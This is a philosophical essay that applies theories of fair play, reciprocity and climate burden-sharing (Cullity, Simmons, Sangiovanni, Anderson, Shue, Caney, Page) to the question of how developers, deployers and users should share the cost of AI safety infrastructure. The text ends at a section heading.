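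The condition about other demands distinguishes the elves' case from the fishermen's. If the elves' bill were binding, fairness would make everyone liable for any unrequested service that was worth its price. Commerce would become very inefficient, and nearly everyone would be poorer. Treating the lake scheme as binding, by contrast, would commit people only to fairly assessed sacrifices that protect everyone's livelihood, which would leave them better off. "Practically everyone" allows for a few exceptions, such as the elves, who might profit from the inefficiency.

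Local custom can make someone owe money for shoe repairs they didn't knowingly request. Cullity describes an area where leaving shoes outside is an established way of asking for repairs. A newcomer who leaves shoes out without knowing this still owes money for the repair, because people there can choose whether to have their shoes repaired, and the custom works well for everybody.

The last condition excuses a person only if she is actually objecting. Cullity thinks a gangster who keeps more than his share of the takings is free riding on his associates, even though extortion is wrong. An immoral scheme gives people a reason to refuse to take part, but this gangster isn't refusing on moral grounds.

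Cullity also argues that the Fare-Evader and the fisherman are both unfair, even though she takes her benefit and he merely receives his. Her intention to get the benefit can't be what makes taking it unfair, because honest passengers have the same intention. Nor can an intention to ride without paying, since someone might board meaning to pay, notice that nobody is checking, and decide not to. The fisherman might say that he, unlike her, would be happy for nobody to contribute. Cullity replies that this preference is irrational when his livelihood depends on the cleaning. He thinks both are unfair because they depend on others' willingness to pay and are unwilling to pay themselves.

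This is a strong argument, but someone who thinks acceptance matters could reply that the Fare-Evader could have avoided the charge by walking, whereas the fisherman could avoid it only by giving up his living or moving to another lake. People usually have more reason to complain about a charge they couldn't avoid, whatever anyone intended. Cullity could answer that the fisherman comes out ahead even after paying. That makes the charge easier to justify, but it doesn't show that the lost choice is irrelevant.

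### Why free riding offends against equality

Fair play is an egalitarian ground because it rules out one party giving itself a privilege. Public transport exists because passengers accept that they have to pay. Cullity's Fare-Evader exempts herself while relying on the others to pay, which Cullity calls "objectionably preferential treatment". The objection holds even if her ride harms nobody, because she has no better claim to a free ride than the other passengers.

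Hart's version has a similar basis. He argued that if people have any moral rights, they have an equal right to be free. Course notes from Pomona College explain how this leads to fair play: some people have given up freedom to produce a good that everyone can enjoy, and restricting the others in the same way makes everyone equally free again. *Hart on Natural Rights* criticises his claim about the equal right to be free as untenable in its original form. Fair play doesn't have to rely on that claim, though, because Cullity's argument starts from the example of someone dodging a bus fare and assumes no natural rights.

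This is a thin kind of equality, because it rules out exempting oneself but doesn't say how much each party should pay. Suppose a tool costs £10 million and is worth £16 million to a large developer and £4 million to a small one. If they split the cost equally, the small developer pays £5 million for a £4 million benefit, so Cullity's net benefit condition excuses it. But both developers gain overall if the small one pays anything less than £4 million, including nothing. People need a separate view about fair shares to choose between these divisions.

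Simmons suggests that burdens should be proportional to benefits. The large developer would then pay £8 million and the small one £2 million, leaving them £8 million and £2 million better off. If they started with £80 million and £20 million, they would end with £88 million and £22 million. Neither would have been free riding, and the large developer would still be four times as rich, but the gap between them would have grown by £6 million.

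Fair play also implies little about what is owed to people outside the scheme. If gangsters can owe one another fair shares of a racket, the equality among them does nothing for their victims. Similarly, developers could split the cost of their safety tools fairly while people harmed by AI products got nothing.

### A developer that uses a shared test suite

None of these philosophers was writing about AI, so applying their conditions to it involves some guesswork. Suppose a developer runs a shared test suite on each of its models before release. The suite saves the developer £300,000 a year in engineering work, but the developer contributes neither money nor code to it.

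A developer that uses a government institute's public safety toolkit may owe nothing in return, even though it resembles the Fare-Evader. Cullity defines a "scheme" as a practice that provides benefits by making requirements of the people who benefit. An institute that publishes a toolkit for anyone to use makes no such requirement, so a developer that uses it is accepting a gift, and the institute has no reason to complain.

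Simmons sees no reason why a scheme needs rules, and he thinks a person may have to do their part even if no rule specifies it, so he would be less quick to excuse a company that uses shared infrastructure without contributing. This seems right for some infrastructure. The AI Incident Database is free to use, but its maintainers have appealed for money, so a company that relies on it every week can hardly assume that everyone involved is happy to maintain it as a gift. Cullity's definition gives the more plausible answer for a toolkit that a government released free of charge and can afford to maintain.

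Suppose instead that the maintainers ask every commercial user for £50,000 a year and rely on honesty to collect it. The developer is still £250,000 better off after paying. Practically everyone benefits from a general practice of paying the advertised price for what one chooses to use, so using the suite without paying is fare evasion. However, the maintainers have to announce the fee before the suite is used. If they offered it for free and later sent bills for past years, they would be behaving like the elves. If such bills became binding, companies would be wary of using anything that others publish for free, including safety tools.

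The developer might object that the suite favours a rival's models, or that the fee is too high for a small firm. Cullity thinks that someone who has voluntarily taken something at an advertised price can no longer justifiably refuse to pay on such grounds. His example is a member of a time-share scheme who takes the holiday and then refuses to pay because other members are being overcharged. A developer with a serious objection should say so and stop using the suite.

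### A developer that never asked for lower risk

Suppose most developers pay for outside testing and exchange warnings about dangerous weaknesses, and this makes an industry-wide disaster less likely. One developer uses neither the testing nor the warnings and never asked the others to do anything. It is safer anyway, so it resembles the Recalcitrant Fisherman.

A developer passes the net benefit test if the safety it gets from the others is worth more than its share of the cost, as it is for each firm in the earlier example of five developers. It may also count burdens that the others are responsible for. If the large developers wrote a testing standard that only a company with hundreds of engineers could meet, a small developer can count the burden this places on it, which could easily outweigh the benefit it receives.

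Cullity's condition about other demands is harder to apply, because the result depends on which demands are comparable. If developers must help pay for protection that each of them needs and none can buy alone, practically everyone gains. But if anyone who makes the world safer may charge everyone who benefits, companies would also face demands for payment from security researchers, vaccine makers, road engineers and many others. Cullity answers that demands are comparable when fairness requires people to treat them alike. He admits that his conditions for one kind of unfairness refer to other kinds, and says he never meant to define fairness from scratch. This is reasonable, but it means that people who disagree about which demands are alike can't use the condition to settle their dispute.

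The developer might also say that the risk was never real. On Cullity's account, a developer that sincerely believed this would still be unfair if it had ignored good evidence, because the account covers goods that a person either realises or ought to realise are worth paying for. But where experts disagree about how large a risk is, or whether a testing scheme reduces it, it is hard to insist that a company ought to have known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a related objection to fair play as a basis for obeying the state, that nobody owes a contribution while the group is still arguing about which benefits to produce. That seems too strong as a general rule, since any stubborn member could cancel the duty by continuing to argue. The objection has more force against a demand to fund one particular tool than against a demand to do something about safety.

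The fisherman may also seem unfair partly because he pollutes. Cullity tries to set this aside by supposing that one man's pollution is too slight to affect the fish. Developers are rarely so harmless, because a single careless one can endanger many people. A reader who feels that the reluctant developer owes something may be reacting to the risks it creates, which would be a reason to act even if no other company had done anything.

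### A user who gains little

Under the principle of fair play, a person who uses a free chatbot a few times a year to write party invitations owes the least. Suppose shared testing makes the chatbot worth £2 a year more to her, and somebody proposes that every user contribute £10.

Cullity discusses a poor man whose town starts keeping its pavements immaculate. The price is fair for such good work, but he would be better off keeping his money and having ordinary pavements. He isn't favouring himself by refusing to pay, because paying would leave him worse off than if the scheme didn't exist. The same reasoning applies to the user and her £10.

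A smaller charge might be acceptable. If the testing costs half its total value to everyone, her proportional share is £1. Simmons thinks that people who accept even a very small share of the benefits must carry a small share of the burdens. So she may owe something, though perhaps less than it would cost to collect.

A lower risk of catastrophe may be worth far more to her than a slightly better chatbot, but she gets that benefit whether or not she uses AI, as does her neighbour who has never used it. If that benefit creates a duty of fair play, she owes it as one of the people the infrastructure protects, and her use of AI for party invitations is irrelevant to it.

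### Whether a recipient takes part at all

It is doubtful that the invitation-writer has accepted the benefits of testing. She chose to use a chatbot, but she may not know that anybody tests it. Simmons thinks people owe nothing under fair play unless they have accepted the benefits. As Cullity quotes him, this means either trying to get them and succeeding, or taking them "willingly and knowingly". On this view the user owes nothing, and neither does a developer that is unaware that other companies' work protects it, or one that knows but would rather they stopped.

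This rests on a doubt about whether such people belong to the scheme at all. Simmons thinks fair play depends on a special relationship among participants, some of whom have made sacrifices that let the others benefit. A person who happens to live nearby may have no such relationship with them. In his example, a resident enjoys the results of a neighbourhood improvement scheme but won't join it. Simmons grants that most people would call this unfair but argues that they are mistaken.

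Cullity replies that Simmons's own version of the principle rests only on ordinary feelings about fairness, so he can't dismiss those feelings when they are inconvenient. If another principle fits both the improvement scheme and Nozick's examples, Simmons should accept it. This is a good reply to Simmons, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't share the feeling about the resident.

The requirement of acceptance excuses fewer AI companies than it might seem to. A developer that downloads a test suite has tried to get the benefit and succeeded. A deployer that advertises its chatbot as having passed the industry's shared safety tests is taking a benefit willingly and knowingly, even if it never ran the tests. It is much more doubtful that a company has accepted a benefit when all it gets is a lower chance of disaster, because acceptance requires some act and there may be nothing the company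 can do to accept a lower risk.

### Infrastructure that does not yet exist

Fair play has a more basic limit, which Cullity describes in a July 2025 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If nobody contributes, nobody is claiming a privilege that the others have given up, so it is hard to see how one non-contributor treats another unfairly. Cullity points out that a group might, in theory, bring a catastrophe on all its members without any of them doing wrong.

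Suppose twelve developers would all benefit from an independent laboratory for testing dangerous capabilities, but none has offered any money. None is taking advantage of the others. Once a few start paying, the rest may become free riders. The duty not to free ride therefore begins only after some developers have contributed without being bound by it, and a developer can avoid it by contributing no less than the others do. This is a problem for anyone who uses fair play to explain why developers should build infrastructure that doesn't exist yet.

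The entry's one reply concerns resources that people use up. It uses the popular story that the people of Easter Island exhausted their natural resources, without endorsing it as history. If everyone in a generation used the resources freely, none of them could complain about the others, but the last generation could complain that its predecessors took more than their fair share of something that might have lasted. Developers can also use up a shared resource, for example by training their models on published test questions. Later testers could complain even if nobody had organised a scheme to protect the questions. The complaint doesn't extend easily to a laboratory that no one has built, because there is nothing yet to use up.

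Another possible reply is that developers seldom start from nothing. Researchers already publish tests, volunteers already report incidents, and a new laboratory would build on their work, so a company that benefits from that work might owe a share of whatever the field needs next. But this defines the scheme very broadly. If any contribution to AI safety made every beneficiary responsible for every later project, anyone could start a project and send out bills, which is what worried Nozick. The reply is more convincing when the new project is needed to keep an existing one useful, for example when a test suite no longer reveals anything about current models and its maintainers need to write another.

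The tiger fence suggests a third reply. The villagers have only proposed to collect wood, so there is no fence to free ride on yet, but the refusal already seems unfair. According to the entry, those who defend a duty in such cases imagine everyone discussing in good faith what rules to live by, without claiming special privileges. In that discussion, it would be unreasonable to propose going without protection that requires little from each person, or leaving the whole burden to the others. A developer that rejected every reasonable plan for a badly needed laboratory would be unreasonable by the same standard, even if no one had contributed yet.

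This argument no longer depends on what others have sacrificed, but on what people could reasonably propose to one another. The entry raises the objection that someone who would rather be left alone can ask why the standards for reasonable members of a group should apply to a person who never wanted to join. A hermit living far from the village might press this objection with some success. A developer that sells its models to the same customers as the others, and whose accidents could hurt the same public, would find it harder to claim that the group is just a club it chose not to join.

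## Joint production as a ground of equality

Fair play forbids a developer to exempt itself from work that others are doing, but it doesn't settle how much each party should give or get. Some egalitarians think this depends on what the parties produce together. If people jointly provide a good that they all badly need, they may owe one another something close to equality. The political philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni gave a prominent version of this argument in "Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State" (2007).

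### Sangiovanni on fellow citizens

Sangiovanni argues that people should limit inequality within their own country, even if they do not owe the same to people abroad, because of what residents do for one another. Other philosophers had argued that a state must justify residents' shares to them because it forces them to obey its laws. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, quotes Sangiovanni's central claim that justice demands equality among people who provide one another with "a central class of collective goods". These are the goods people need to form and act on a plan for their lives, such as protection from physical attack and a stable system of property rights.

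A successful surgeon, for example, earns her income partly through talent and effort. But she couldn't earn it in a country without safe streets, enforceable contracts and general respect for property. She has these things because millions of others obey the law and pay taxes, including many who earn far less than she does. On Sangiovanni's view, she owes them a fair return for making her success possible, and this limits how unequal her share and theirs may be.

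Sangiovanni thinks very little cooperation is enough to create this debt. One of his examples is a "night-watchman" state, which provides police, courts and an army but no schools, health care or redistribution. Even in such a state, he argues, the rich can acquire and keep their wealth only if the poor also obey the property laws and help pay for the police. He concludes that the rich do not give the poor a fair return if they merely go on supporting the minimal state.

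His other example is the disability rights movement. Disabled citizens obey the law, pay taxes and help sustain social norms, yet inaccessible buildings, inflexible working hours and extra costs shut them out of the society they help maintain. Sangiovanni concludes that other citizens owe them equality for this contribution, not just compensation for a misfortune.

The size of a person's contribution doesn't affect the return they can claim. As Heaney puts it, a citizen who contributes *x* units has no claim to more than a citizen who contributes *x* − 1.

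### Anderson on the economy

Elizabeth Anderson had applied a similar idea to the whole economy in 1999. She wants workers and consumers to regard everything the economy produces as the joint product of everyone's work. Michael Jordan, she points out, couldn't have scored so many baskets if nobody had swept the court. She thinks that crediting parts of the output to particular people, before settling what is just, arbitrarily leaves out other causes of that output.

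Anderson then borrows a test from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A reason for a policy is acceptable only if anyone who takes part in the economy could give it to anyone else who does. Suppose a fisherman loses a hand at work, and the people who eat his fish tell him to pay for his own treatment because he chose a dangerous job. Anderson thinks they can't justify this to him, since they in effect commissioned him to take the risk. The same reasoning would apply to contractors who read and label abusive chatbot conversations for a safety test. If the work makes them ill, the firms that use the test can't dismiss their claims because they applied for the job.

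Sangiovanni's conception of equality concerns how large inequalities may be. Anderson requires that everyone have enough to escape oppression and take part in society as an equal, but she allows unequal incomes above that level.

### The argument applied to AI safety

Neither of them was writing about AI, so the following argument is an adaptation that neither has made or endorsed:

1. People who jointly provide the basic collective goods that they need to form and pursue a plan of life owe one another a fair return on egalitarian terms.
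2. Where people's lives depend on AI, shared safety infrastructure is such a good.
3. Developers, deployers and users jointly provide it.
4. A party that leaves the burdens of providing it to the others denies them a fair return.
5. So developers, deployers and users owe contributions on egalitarian terms.

Suppose forty ambulance services use one developer's model to decide which emergency calls are most urgent. They share a register of its mistakes and a set of recorded calls for testing each new version, which together cost £2 million a year. The developer gives testers access to unreleased versions, the services provide staff time, and callers report errors and let testers use recordings of their calls. The example favours the argument, because lives depend on the model and all three groups help to check it, but someone could still reasonably reject any of the four premises.

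### Why unequal inputs should earn an equal return

Ordinary reciprocity means returning good in proportion to the good one has received, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reciprocity* (1998). If a neighbour lends you a ladder, you owe him a small favour. So it's unclear why reciprocity would give a caller who reports one error the same claim as an ambulance service that spends £50,000 a year on the register.

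Anderson would answer that nobody can measure the inputs in the way that proportional returns require. Checking a new version of the model takes the recordings, staff to run the tests, and access to the model. Suppose the check prevents £900,000 of harm, but none if any of the three is missing. Withdrawing any one input would then lose the full £900,000. If each contributor received that amount, the total would be £2.7 million, three times what the check is worth.

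This is a good objection to one way of measuring contributions, but it doesn't show that equal shares are right. The parties could divide the benefits in proportion to what each spent. Some inputs are also easy to compare. An ambulance service that files 300 useful error reports has plainly done more than a similar one that files three.

Sangiovanni's answer seems different. Freeman, in *The Social and Institutional Bases of Distributive Justice*, reads him as starting from luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off than others because of circumstances they don't deserve, such as inborn talent or family wealth. Reciprocity then determines who owes equality to whom. On this reading, a large contributor has no claim to a larger return if it was able to give more only because of good luck.

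Freeman thinks this argument is risky. People who want equality worldwide start from the same view and point out that nobody deserves to be born in a poor country. If undeserved inequality is the problem, it's hard to see why cooperation should determine who can complain about it. For example, an ambulance service abroad may be too poor to test its AI, which is bad luck for its patients whether or not the service has ever helped with the register.

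Sangiovanni could reply that undeserved inequality becomes unjust only among people who produce things together. Suppose two islands have never been in contact, and one has better soil. The farmers on the richer island haven't treated the others unfairly. If the islanders then build a harbour together, they have to decide how to divide the proceeds, and better soil does little to justify a larger share. On this account, the argument depends on both luck and cooperation. The position is coherent, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks the poorer farmers had a complaint before the harbour existed.

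Even if the reply succeeds, it supports less equality among AI companies than among citizens. A legal system makes almost all income possible, so Sangiovanni can apply equality to incomes in general. The register makes possible only a small part of the developer's income, so the argument could hardly require the developer to split its profits equally with forty ambulance services and everyone who calls them. At most, it requires them to share the register's protection and its burdens equally, and people could still disagree about whether equal burdens are equal payments or equal sacrifices.

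### People who cannot contribute

If people earn equality by contributing, those who can't contribute seem to have no claim to it. Discussing this problem in 1990, Allen Buchanan contrasted theories on which only contributors to a cooperative scheme have claims of justice with "subject-centred" theories, which base claims on people's own needs or capacities. A two-year-old who needs an ambulance has filed no error reports and given nothing else to the register, but that is no reason for the services to test the model only on calls about adults.

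Sangiovanni's standard for contributing is low enough to include most disabled adults, as his example shows, but it excludes toddlers and adults whose cognitive disabilities are too severe for them to follow any rules.

Some people count as non-contributors only because of how others define a contribution. Anderson includes unpaid carers among those who take part in production, since they raise future workers and free others to take jobs. Stuart White, in Boston Review, describes how opinions of unpaid care have changed. In 1911 the liberal writer Leonard Hobhouse could treat a mother who stayed at home with her children as performing a service that deserved pay. By the early 1990s, single mothers who did the same in the United States had become a symbol of parasitism.

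A badly designed scheme can also prevent people from contributing. If patients can report errors only by telephone, a deaf patient can't report them. The services could add a text form, and they shouldn't treat her as owed less because they haven't. The toddler, however, couldn't report an error using any form.

Rawls wrote in 1963 that people owe justice to those capable of a sense of justice, not only to those who can benefit others. This includes toddlers if a capacity they will develop later counts, but it may still exclude some people with very severe cognitive disabilities.

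Andrew Lister has a better reply, which treats reciprocity as a limit on duties of equality rather than their source. People who are able to do their part can lose their claim to full equality by refusing, but those who are unable to do it keep theirs. White describes a similar attitude to welfare, in which people are willing to share unconditionally with those who can't help themselves but expect something in return from those who can. He thinks this broadly fits the evidence from polls and experiments.

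This reply preserves the toddler's claim but weakens the argument. If she has as strong a claim to protection as anyone else, her claim can't come from joint production. Joint production might still explain what the developer and the ambulance services owe one another, but they would need a different reason to make the register protect everybody.

### Whether safety infrastructure is a basic good

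The claim that safety infrastructure is a basic good faces the same difficulty as Klosko's argument about indispensable goods, because people can live well without most AI safety tools. Callers need an ambulance, and the register only helps it reach them in time.

But people also value courts as a means of deterring theft and settling disputes, so safety infrastructure could be basic even though it merely supports something else. It matters more whether what it supports would survive without it. The register is useful but replaceable if trained staff still listen to every emergency call and can overrule the model. If the services have dismissed those staff, however, an unnoticed fault could delay ambulances in all forty areas at once, and the register may be one of the few ways to discover it.

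So the premise is more plausible the more people depend on the AI system in question. Tools for testing models that dispatch ambulances or decide welfare claims are much more plausibly basic goods than a benchmark for chatbots' jokes. The tools also have to work, so a register that staff fill in for show and nobody reads is not a basic good, even if people badly need the service it covers.

Treating the register as a small part of public security, which everyone agrees is basic, might avoid the issue, but it wouldn't single out developers, deployers and users. Everyone who obeys the law and pays taxes helps to provide public security, so the developer would owe a contribution as one taxpayer among millions, and making the model would give it no special duty. That might be a good argument for funding the register out of general taxation.

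### Whether firms can be parties

Sangiovanni describes a relation among people who have lives to plan. A company has no life to plan, and although it can go bankrupt, it can't be humiliated or grow old in poverty. It is therefore hard to see why anyone should mind that one company is richer than another. A small developer has no obvious complaint if a large one has a thousand times its revenue.

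One reply is that a company's duties are a way of organising what people owe one another, and that the people who matter are those who own the company, work for it or buy from it. This is plausible, but it makes the argument harder to apply. Suppose the developer gives £1 million a year to the register and then raises each ambulance service's fee by £25,000. The forty services pay back the whole £1 million, so the developer appears to contribute but bears none of the cost. If the services are publicly funded, the money comes from taxpayers. Anyone who wants equality among people has to find out who ultimately bears the cost, and in more complicated cases this may be impossible.

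Another reply is that companies can be parties in their own right, but to a less demanding relation. They can make agreements and keep or break them. Rawls thought of nations similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), he described "peoples" as corporate agents that should honour their treaties and treat one another as equal parties to them. But he did not think they owed one another equal wealth. In his view, once a people has enough to maintain decent institutions, it can't complain merely because another is richer.

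Rawls did object to inequality between peoples when it damages their relations, for instance by preventing a poor people from negotiating as an equal. Maffettone (2014), in *Reciprocity, Equality and International Justice*, similarly suggests that we should worry about how inequality affects poverty reduction and the shape of international institutions.

This seems a good model for AI companies. A small developer can't reasonably demand that a large one share its wealth, but it can complain if the large one uses that wealth to dictate the industry's testing standard. On this view, firms in a shared scheme owe one another equal standing but not equal resources. Callers, unlike the ambulance services, are people, so the developer may owe them more.

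The parties may also not be producing anything together. The developer sells its model to the services, and a sale does not usually make the buyer and seller partners. Brian Barry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that freely undertaken trade presumably benefits both sides without creating duties of fair play. Prehistoric people traded pottery and weapons, but he saw no reason to regard the Beaker Folk and their trading partners as a single cooperative enterprise.

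In *Exchange and solidarity*, Maguire (2025) discusses a more favourable view of trade, on which an exchange can be a joint activity for mutual benefit. Maguire resists this defence of the market and prefers an ideal in which people produce things out of care for one another. Anderson would also reject Barry's view, since she treats the whole economy as joint production.

The ambulance example doesn't depend on who is right about trade, because the developer, the services and some callers maintain the register together and would still do so if the developer gave its model away. But a shop that buys a customer-service chatbot has not helped provide any shared safety tool, and neither have the customers who chat with it. The premise that developers, deployers and users jointly provide the infrastructure is true of some tools but false of many others.

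### What contributors are due and who must contribute

Suppose a second developer starts selling a rival model to ambulance services. It studies the register to avoid the faults of the existing model but adds nothing to it. Sangiovanni's theory is mainly about what contributors can claim from one another. The second developer hasn't contributed, so perhaps it can't claim anything, but that doesn't mean it has a duty to contribute.

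His minimal state helps to close this gap. There, the rich owe the poor a return because they benefit from what the poor do, and they would still benefit if they evaded their own taxes. So someone can owe a return without having contributed. The second developer likewise benefits from the register, and so owes something to the people who maintain it.

But the second developer might not owe the ambulance services help with the register. The rich in the minimal state would repay the poor by accepting a more equal division of income, not by joining the police. The second developer could likewise give the ambulance services a discount and leave the register to them. Anyone defending the argument's conclusion has to explain why the developer should reciprocate by helping to maintain the register.

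Part of the explanation is that burdens affect each party's net gain. Suppose the register is worth £100,000 a year to each of two ambulance services, but the first spends £80,000 on staff to maintain it and the second spends nothing. Both get the same protection, but the first ends up £20,000 better off and the second £100,000. Someone who thinks they should gain equally has to count the work as well as the protection. A cash payment from the second service to the first would equalise their gains, so this is a reason to share costs but not necessarily tasks.

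Access to models is harder to replace with cash. Only the second developer can let testers examine its model before release. If it refuses and offers a discount instead, the services still won't know whether the model can recognise a stroke.

Anderson's test also counts against the second developer, which would have to tell the staff who maintain the register, "You do the work, and we'll use it to sell you a product." The developer could say, more persuasively, that the services would keep the register anyway and that their patients benefit from a safer rival model. That might excuse it from contributing a large share, but it doesn't justify contributing nothing when the staff could use its help.

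Callers are in a weaker position than developers, which affects what others may ask of them. White argues that a community must secure fair background conditions in how it distributes assets and opportunities before it can demand contributions from people. Otherwise, badly disadvantaged people could have a duty to cooperate in their own exploitation. He leaves open exactly what these conditions are. Someone having a heart attack can't choose another dispatch system, and she probably had no say in choosing this one. The developer and the services should give callers a reliable system and a way to challenge its mistakes before claiming that callers owe them anything.

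### Thinner cooperation and weaker duties

As Heaney describes Sangiovanni's theory, duties are strongest within a state and weaken as cooperative ties loosen. Members of a regional body such as the European Union have some distributive duties to one another, but they owe less than fellow citizens do. People with no such ties have no egalitarian duties to one another.

Cooperation on AI safety is much more limited than cooperation among citizens. The developer and the ambulance services share one register, and any of them could leave it without emigrating. Freeman thinks that each kind of cooperation has its own standard of reciprocity, and that people who want an egalitarian standard among citizens must explain what is special about citizenship. By the same reasoning, nobody should assume that the standard for citizens applies to organisations that share a test suite.

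These organisations might instead owe one another a minimum. Intropi's *Towards a Just Europe?* discusses a proposal of this kind by João Labareda, who holds that justice in the EU includes protecting welfare goods such as education and health care up to the level people need to take part in a democracy. Intropi thinks the EU may have to redistribute more than this. But members of a safety scheme have much less to do with one another than EU member states do, so a minimum is a more plausible standard for them.

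With a minimum standard, every service in the ambulance example would receive enough testing and warnings to use the model safely, and none would have to pay so much that it could no longer do so. An equal split of the £2 million is £50,000 each. Suppose a small rural service has only £60,000 for all its safety work and needs £30,000 of that for its own checks. It could pay £30,000, and the other 39 would each pay about £513 extra. The services wouldn't have to compare sacrifices among those that can easily afford £50,000, as they would under full equality.

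A minimum is not the kind of equality Sangiovanni wants among citizens, and someone might object that it is not equality at all. But Anderson thinks that people often need enough of something, not an equal amount, to stand as equals. The ambulance services could follow her by giving the rural service the same vote as the others on what the register tests. This version of the argument is easier to defend because no one has to show that a group of AI companies and their customers resembles a state. A rich developer would also owe much less, since it could do its duty by paying just enough to keep the poorest members above the minimum.

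### Before anyone has built anything

Joint production, like fair play, doesn't easily explain why anyone would owe contributions to infrastructure that doesn't exist yet. If nobody has started a register, nobody has provided anything that others could owe a return for.

Sangiovanni's theory partly avoids this problem, because every developer already benefits from a jointly provided good, the legal order that protects its property and enforces its contracts. The public, including people who have never used AI, maintains that order. The people behind a successful developer therefore owe the public a fair return even before anyone has built a safety tool, and they could make part of that return by paying for one.

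This version doesn't need the premises that safety infrastructure is a basic good or that developers, deployers and users jointly provide it. But the people behind the developer could also make a fair return by paying more tax for schools. The owners of a profitable sweet factory owe the public the same kind of return, yet neither the factory nor its customers have any particular duty to fund AI testing. If developers have that duty, it must be because they differ from sweet makers, most obviously in the risk their models create.

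## Grounds that do not depend on cooperation

Suppose a developer writes all its own tests, consults no incident database and belongs to no industry association. It releases a model that criminals can use to shut down hospitals' computers. The developer isn't free riding, because nobody else's safety work has helped it. It also hasn't helped to produce any shared tool, so it has no fellow producers to whom it owes a return. Most people would still think it ought to do something about the danger to hospitals.

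Climate philosophers have worked on a similar problem, because a country can heat the planet without cooperating with anyone. In the 1992 UN climate treaty, governments endorsed "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all countries share responsibility for dealing with climate change but developed countries should take the lead. Governments could accept this for different reasons, since developed countries had emitted the most, gained the most from emitting and could best afford to pay. In *Distributing the burdens of climate change* (2008), Edward Page argues that these reasons conflict more often than people suppose. They also have different implications for the developer with the dangerous model.

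### Paying for the risk one creates

In *Global environment and international inequality* (1999), Henry Shue starts from the rule that children should clean up their own mess. A factory owner who keeps the profits and leaves others with the pollution makes himself better off by making them worse off. Shue concludes that the people harmed may demand that he carry extra burdens in future, at least as large as the unfair advantage he took, "in order to restore equality". This demand goes further than the OECD's 1974 polluter-pays rule, which only requires prices to include the cost of future pollution.

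If hospitals have to buy extra security because of the developer's model, the developer is like the factory owner. It owes them something even if no other developer has spent anything on safety, whereas fair play applies only once others are contributing. Because it owes this to the hospitals and their patients, its competitors can't release it from the obligation.

By Shue's reasoning, the developer can be responsible for the damage even if nobody could have foreseen the attacks, because responsibility is different from punishment. He thinks it would be unfair to charge early factory owners double or triple damages for warming they couldn't have predicted, but fair to hold them responsible for the damage itself. Someone who says "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" is treating the other person as a servant.

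Simon Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, thinks this is too hard on people who were excusably ignorant. He imagines someone who steps on a spot on the ground and, with no way of knowing, harms people on the other side of the world. Making this person pay seems unfair. But if stepping there also benefited them, they have less to complain about, and Caney would charge them up to the value of that benefit. A developer that earned £2 million from a model and unforeseeably caused £50 million of damage would then owe £2 million.

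Few AI developers can claim complete ignorance, since the heads of several leading ones have publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. But they can give a general warning without knowing of a particular fault. Caney considers people who only had reason to think their emissions might be harmful. Intuitively, they should pay less than people who knew, but he sees no obvious answer to how much less.

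This ground is mainly corrective, despite Shue's talk of equality, because it repairs a loss that one party has imposed on another. If a start-up worth £3 million causes £1 million of damage to a bank worth £10 billion, making the start-up pay widens the gap between them. The ground becomes egalitarian when it rests on the principle that nobody may shift burdens onto people who are worse off. That principle applies to a rich developer that leaves a poor hospital to buy its own protection, but not to the start-up that damages the bank.

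A developer with a duty to reduce a risk has to fund shared infrastructure only if it can't remove the danger by itself, by fixing its model or withdrawing it. For example, copies of the model may already be in circulation, so that hospitals need a common channel for warning one another about attacks. Patients may also need outside testers, since they have little reason to take the developer's word that it has fixed the fault. A developer that did remove the danger alone would owe nothing more on this ground, even if the shared infrastructure were short of money.

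### Profiting from a risk that someone else created

An advertising agency uses the same model to write slogans and saves £200,000 a year. It had no part in making the model, and its fees are too small to affect whether the model stays on sale. It may still owe something under the beneficiary-pays principle. Page argues that anyone who benefits from an activity should, in fairness, help to manage its bad effects. In climate politics, the principle covers people who emitted nothing themselves but live in countries that past emissions made rich.

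The agency has already paid the developer for its useful work, so any further debt wouldn't be one of fair play. The agency would owe it to the hospitals, because it profits from an activity that puts them in danger.

People often receive such benefits without choosing them, and Page admits that it seems unfair to charge them for something they couldn't refuse. Nozick's occupants had the same complaint about the books. Page partly answers this objection with a wider idea of reciprocity, in which people can repay earlier generations by protecting later ones. The objection applies less to the agency than to someone born into an industrial country, because the agency chose to buy the model and can cancel its subscription.

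In the later *Give it up for climate change*, Page (2012) prefers a version he calls the "unjust enrichment" principle. Under this principle, the agency could owe much less. Suppose the developer charged the agency £5,000 less because it had skipped its safety tests. Only that £5,000 came from the risk, since the other £195,000 came from good slogans.

Some philosophers doubt that innocent beneficiaries owe anything special. *Scepticism about Beneficiary Pays* concludes that the critics have made important points but the beneficiary pays principle is still worth developing. The principle's defenders apply it at least when nobody can get compensation from the people who did the harm. This seems to be its best use in AI, where a developer may have gone bankrupt by the time hospitals need the money. The principle isn't especially egalitarian, because a struggling charity that saved money with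 the model would owe on the same terms as the agency.

### Paying because one can afford to

Shue also argues that those with the most resources should normally contribute the most. He imagines three parties with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 a year, the poorest of whom needs $750 to survive. If each pays a third, the richest keeps $6,000 and the next $2,000, but the poorest keeps $600, too little to survive. Equal rates therefore seem fair only if we ignore what each party has left.

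The ability-to-pay principle is meant to avoid making the worst-off even worse off, which Shue thinks matters whether or not the existing inequality is fair. This makes it an egalitarian way to divide a sacrifice. However, Shue applies it to parties who are all already "bound to contribute" to a common endeavour, so it can't by itself show that a developer outside every scheme is bound to contribute to one. Page similarly objects that the principle doesn't explain why those who are able to pay should do so.

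Caney argues that the rich should pay for climate costs that can't fairly be charged to any living polluter. The polluter may be dead or too poor, or the warming may have been natural. If the rich don't pay, either the poor must or the victims suffer. Every option burdens somebody who isn't at fault, but the rich have the weakest complaint because they can pay without giving up anything they reasonably need. Caney compares this to a diner who sees someone at the next table suddenly fall seriously ill. The diner should help if they can, and it would be odd to refuse because they hadn't caused the illness.

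AI could produce similar leftovers. For example, anonymous programmers may alter a public model and release a version that attacks hospitals, and nobody may ever find them. On Caney's reasoning, a rich company should help pay for protection even if it has never released a model. But the same reasoning applies to an equally rich company that makes sweets, so it is difficult to use this ground to support a special duty for developers.

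### Equal claims to protection

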